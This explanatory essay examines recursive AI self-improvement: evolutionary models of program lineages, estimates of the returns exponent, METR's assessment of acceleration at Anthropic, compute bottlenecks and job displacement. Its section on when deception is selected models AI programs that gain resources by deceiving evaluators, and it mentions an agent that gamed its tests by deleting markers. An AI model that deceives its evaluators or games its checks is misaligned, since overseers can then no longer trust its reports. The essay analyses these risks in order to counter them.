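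Suppose fitness can't exceed 10 and a fifth of all successors are locked copies. Even if a line of programs keeps designing successors with a fitness of 10, its unlocked members multiply by at most 8 per generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 9 multiply by 9, so they outgrow all the programs that are still changing.

This guarantee has a drawback for anyone hoping for endless improvement, because Harris proves that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Locked copies design nothing new, so innovation's share of the activity shrinks toward zero as fitness approaches its maximum.

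A weaker condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run average growth, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever. AIDE² has a simpler safeguard. Its outer loop keeps the existing version until a rewrite gets a higher grade, so the recorded grade can never fall. A worse agent can still replace a better one if it gets a lucky grade.

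### When deception is selected

Harris also asks what happens if people give computing power to AIs that merely appear useful. He assumes a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. He also assumes these parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, both parts then converge to their highest reachable values.

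For example, if capability adds up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 2, an honest program with full capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable, fully deceptive one has 12. If both only copy themselves, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, or about sixfold in ten generations. High capability does not protect the honest lineage, because the deceptive one can be just as capable.

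The result depends on deception being rewarded, so it could reverse if evaluators caught deception often enough. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as the agent that deleted the markers did.

A population of programs may be unsafe even if almost all of them behave well. As the population converges, the share of programs far below maximum fitness shrinks towards zero, but such programs can still appear, and a single one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

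### Why neither theory produces ever-faster growth

Lo and Zhao keep the learning rate, the reach of each variant, the number of variants and the evaluator constant across generations, so a lineage that adapts well does not become better at adapting. They say that in recursive self-improvement, better systems may also get better at improving, and they leave this feedback to future research.

If learning closed a larger share of the remaining gap in each generation, adaptation would be faster but would still end at the optimum. Suppose the share was 10 per cent in the first generation, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. About 50 per cent of the original gap would remain after three generations, compared with 73 per cent at a constant 10 per cent. Progress can continue only if there is always something further to gain, and the model contains only one change in the environment.

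In Harris's tree, later programs can be better designers, since each program has its own probabilities of producing each successor. But the theory doesn't guarantee that better designers will appear, or predict how soon. If fitness has a ceiling, growth settles at a constant factor per generation.

Harris proves that, without a ceiling, growth can outpace any exponential, provided programs keep a fixed chance of producing successors at least as fit as themselves. But this result comes from assuming that fitter programs are always within reach. The population size in the theorem is also a mathematical convenience for working out each lineage's share. The actual number of programs depends on how much computing power people have, and Harris does not model how that would grow.

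He leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different systems. The last omission matters because AI developers can often copy a rival's improvement, which a lineage on the tree can't do. The theorems about one lineage taking over may therefore exaggerate how easily a leading developer would displace its rivals.

Neither theory yields ever-faster growth without an added assumption about how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next. In the earlier model of self-improvement, the returns exponent r represented this strength, and growth became hyperbolic only when r was above 1. Researchers could look for such a link directly by extending the ignition test. They would put each improved agent in charge of the outer loop in turn, give each the same starting agent to improve, and see whether each needed fewer steps than the last to achieve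 the same gain. Srikanth and colleagues found that even comparing two improvers conclusively would be prohibitively expensive.

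## What measured AI progress shows about acceleration and the leader's advantage

AI companies run a loose version of the ignition test whenever they use a new model to help develop its successor. The test is loose because the companies also hire researchers and buy chips between models, and either can speed up progress without help from AI.

### From lines of code to research results

By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with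 only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research division were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in to guide them at least once in more than half of the cases.

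AI can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who used AI tools with developers who didn't. MIT Sloan reported in September that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. App marketplaces gained new apps, but total app use did not rise. The paper attributes the gap to the steps that still depend on people.

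Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, has estimated what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. A standard economic formula then multiplies a researcher's output by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

He lowers this to about 2.5, mainly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. Research also requires computing power, or compute, to run experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

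pace of research ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times as much labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore corresponds to less than a doubling of the pace of progress, and the gain is smaller still if AI writes longer code than people do for the same purpose.

Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. But in a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when their tasks had taken 19 per cent longer. For some of the same developers, METR (2026) later estimated that AI cut the time by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. The true benefit could be much larger,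 because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that gained the most from AI.

AI does best at research tasks with a fixed, measurable goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 its model made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

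Agents did much worse on a test of open-ended research described in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026). They had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering without help but fell short on the research.

Progress toward a fixed goal also gets harder once people have found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants have spent years cutting the time it takes to train a small language model. METR (2026) estimated in July that another 1 per cent improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. In its preliminary runs, agents were better value than people only for budgets below some threshold between zero and $3,000.

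### A pace about twice as fast

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's overall pace were 1.3 or 3.

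Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the company's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

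METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute for experiments matters too. A company whose researchers can test ideas faster has good reason to buy more compute for the tests. Counting that increase, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 per cent. The extra spending could itself be credited to AI, but part of the feedback would then run through chip purchases, which are much slower than software changes.

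Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the process might not be reinforcing itself. If AI doubles research effort, capability at first grows twice as fast whatever r is. Later, the pace falls if r is 0.7 but keeps rising if r is 1.2. One year of faster progress is too little to tell these cases apart, especially while staff and chips are also increasing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends the trend to fully automated self-improvement in less than a year, but calls this extrapolation naive.

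Public records show that discovery has clearly accelerated in some fields but not in others. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat by then and has sped up much more since. But seven series that track improvements in algorithms showed no clear change in pace. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. A software feedback loop would have to produce better algorithms, so the lack of a clear speedup there is evidence against a strong loop, though AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

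### Estimates of the returns exponent

The simplest way to estimate r compares two growth rates:

r ≈ growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measures efficiency mainly by how little compute a model needs to reach a fixed test score. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Taking natural logarithms gives continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is 1.07.

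The result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is used, and these range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Assuming the same growth in staff, r is 0.49 at the lowest estimate and 2.35 at the highest.

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought produced one with Daniel Eth and another with Tom Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, based theirs on computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several fields.

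| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

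Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. Chan and colleagues list some weaknesses that the estimates share. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger machines, which would make the estimates of r too high. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers from the names on published papers, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Most studies leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low.

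Tadepalli also argues that an r above 1 for efficiency isn't enough. More efficient AI supplies more automated researchers, but the tasks AI can't do come to limit progress, so AI must also learn to do those tasks fast enough. Learning new tasks isn't enough alone either, because it spreads the same compute over more work.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over new tasks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After allowing for the part of this growth that came from more compute, he estimates the returns for new tasks at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

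He then drew values for every uncertain quantity 200,000 times, and both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against treating that share as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are meant to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, and measuring efficiency's growth precisely would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

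### What r = 0.7 and r = 1.2 would mean

Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and nothing else gets in the way. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the time in which better software currently doubles the efficiency of training. In the feedback model, where capability itself supplies the research effort, each doubling then takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. This is 1.35 for r = 0.7 and 0.89 for r = 1.2.

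| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 6.1 months | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 4.0 months | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 0.7, all ten still occur, but the tenth doubling takes more than five years. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Five of the six published ranges for r include 1.2, and three include 0.7.

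Chan and colleagues calculate an even faster takeoff. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields gives an r of about 1.4, and in their equation, adding researchers also speeds up progress more than proportionally. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

### Whether a shortage of compute blocks the loop

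Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. In Forethought's interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers named compute for large experiments as one likely bottleneck. The question is how much faster research would go if only labour increased.

Published guesses differ widely on how much labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Kwa's formula implies about 3.5 times as much as now. Greenblatt guesses about five times in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He interprets an earlier statement by Anthropic as implying about 40 times, which he considers far too high.

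These guesses imply how large r must be for a software-only explosion. If labour has the exponent a in the formula for the pace of research, doubling the pace through labour alone takes 2^(1/a) times as much labour. If past estimates of r reflect researchers and compute growing together, then only the fraction a of the feedback remains when compute stops growing, and the process accelerates only if r is above 1/a.

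| Labour needed to double the pace | Exponent a | r needed with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 5.3 |

Only the highest central estimate of r, 1.89 for language models, exceeds even the lowest of these thresholds. The conversion is rough, because labour and compute may not combine this way once AI labour is very plentiful, but it makes acceleration on existing chips look considerably less likely than the estimates of r alone suggest.

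Whether a software-only explosion is possible may depend on how large experiments need to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest it isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient training doesn't solve this by itself, since experiments and the largest models benefit by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell how much small models can predict about large ones.

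In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI reported that the compute used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but that researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by quickly using more compute on other models. They evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute was in short supply.

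### Why rising test scores can't settle the matter

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

This is a huge improvement in 13 months, but a percentage can't rise past 100. Researchers often convert percentages into odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper limit. The odds on the index rose about 27-fold. If they rose by the same factor in each later period of 13 months, the scores would be:

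| Period | Score at the end | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.3% | 38.8 |
| Second | 95.1% | 53.8 |
| Third | 99.8% | 4.7 |

Progress measured in odds is constant throughout, yet the score appears to speed up and then almost stop. Odds may not be the right scale either. If many projects need the same skill, such as editing video, a model that acquires it will pass them all at once, and the remaining projects may be much harder.

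Open-ended measures avoid the ceiling but have other problems. The time horizon can keep growing, but in spring 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one Claude model, near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a few years without making the next one easier to find.

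Revenue has no fixed ceiling, and Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of revenue increased. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes. The imaginary field of plants showed the same effect when the fertile type was rare.

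A better measure would track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, along with the staff, AI labour and experiments behind each improvement. If the required compute fell faster and faster while staff and chips stayed constant, that would be strong evidence of self-reinforcement. Companies could also run a strict ignition test by giving successive models the same research problem and chips.

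### Fast software and slow factories

The processes in this comparison run at very different speeds. The times for power and factories are typical rather than exact.

| Process | Length of one cycle | Cycles in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human generation | 25 years | 0.4 |
| Breeding foxes or maize | 1 year | 10 |
| Rewriting an agent's harness, as in AIDE² | 2 hours | 45,000 |
| Releasing an improved model | 2–6 months | 20–60 |
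| Training a leading model | 3 months or more | up to 40 |
| Designing a new generation of AI chips | 1–2 years | 5–10 |
| Building a chip factory | 3–5 years | 2–3 |
| Adding a large power supply | 3–10 years | 1–3 |

AI systems can thus go through more design cycles in a year than human ancestors went through generations in 10,000 years. This explains why AI can change faster than brains did, but each cycle can still add less than the last, as happened with Lenski's bacteria.

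How much software can improve during the slow hardware cycles depends on r. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, the feedback model goes through about 18 doublings in that time at r = 1.2, and software would transform AI before the new chips arrived. At r = 0.7, it goes through only four, and progress would increasingly depend on when factories and power stations were finished.

Training runs fall between these extremes. If each new model needs three months of training, a company can't release a completely new one every week, however quickly its AI produces ideas. But the company can make each model much better than the last, or keep improving a finished model with further training and better harnesses. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can compensate for long training runs.

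### Whether a lead compounds or leaks

Followers have so far trailed leaders by only months. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that models with downloadable parameters lag the best closed models by four months. Leading developers can also differ widely on a single test. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's score.

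A follower can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. If capability doubles every 4.5 months, a follower four months behind faces a rival 1.9 times as capable. If progress becomes twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, the ratio rises to 3.4. Followers would have to copy faster to keep the ratio from growing.

Knowledge spreads between AI developers in several ways. A developer that publishes its model's parameters lets competitors build on that model. Competitors can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it mostly helps a follower catch up rather than overtake. Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, and California, where many AI companies are based,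 doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Chips can't be copied like this. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have rented such chips in other countries, but American rules now restrict that too. A follower with the leader's ideas but a tenth of its chips can run fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers. Developers compete for chips, electricity and investment somewhat as species compete for food, so a company that bought most of the supply could hold back rivals even if they had all its knowledge.

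Leading companies can also use a model to build the next one before releasing it, while outsiders cannot yet train on its answers. METR points out that Anthropic also limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building leading language models. The company said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that might speed up other developers. Secrecy and fast progress were two of the conditions under which Yudkowsky expected AI developers to behave more like separate species than like countries that copy one another.

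An early lead does not yet seem to guarantee lasting dominance of the AI market. Under the hyperbolic growth that Eigen and Schuster described, a large established population can keep out a more efficient newcomer. But in Todd's figures, Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI, its larger rival, which was founded more than five years earlier. METR's assessment also does not establish that Anthropic is now moving further ahead of other developers. The index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times when METR included all developers' models, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

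So far, then, most of the leader's advantage has spread to competitors within months. But it will spread more slowly if companies do more of their research with unreleased models. Outsiders would probably be late to notice a growing lead, since they mostly see released models.

### Displacement of human labour

Copying between AI companies protects them from one another, but it doesn't protect workers. If every developer has a model that can do a job well and cheaply, employers need fewer people for that job, no matter which developer is ahead.

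The rise on the Remote Labor Index shows that AI can now match professionals on a substantial share of freelance projects done entirely on a computer. It doesn't mean that 41 per cent of freelancers have lost their work, because clients also have to explain what they want, check the result and decide whom to trust when it is wrong. In Demirer and colleagues' data, steps like these reduced a 180 per cent rise in coding to a 30 per cent rise in releases.

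Early in 2026, employment figures in Britain and the United States showed little sign of an impact from AI, and job advertisements for software engineers were rising, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. National totals can hide losses in particular groups. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. Other causes may explain part of that fall, and both sets of figures predate the strongest current models.

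Whether automation reduces employment depends on how much more of the work people want once it becomes cheaper. Suppose AI takes over 80 per cent of the hours in a job and people must still do the rest. One person can then do the work of five, so employment falls unless demand grows at least fivefold. Demand is growing rapidly at AI companies, where staff has increased by about 140 per cent a year since late 2022, according to a figure Tadepalli cites, even as AI has taken over much of the coding. Few other employers are growing that fast. A company whose customers want only slightly more of its product when the price falls would need far fewer people.

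If AI could also do the remaining 20 per cent, extra demand would no longer protect the job, because employers could meet that demand with more AI. Workers could keep the job only if customers preferred people, the law required human workers, or they cost less than the AI. AI could reach that point through steady improvement, without acceleration and without one developer defeating the others.
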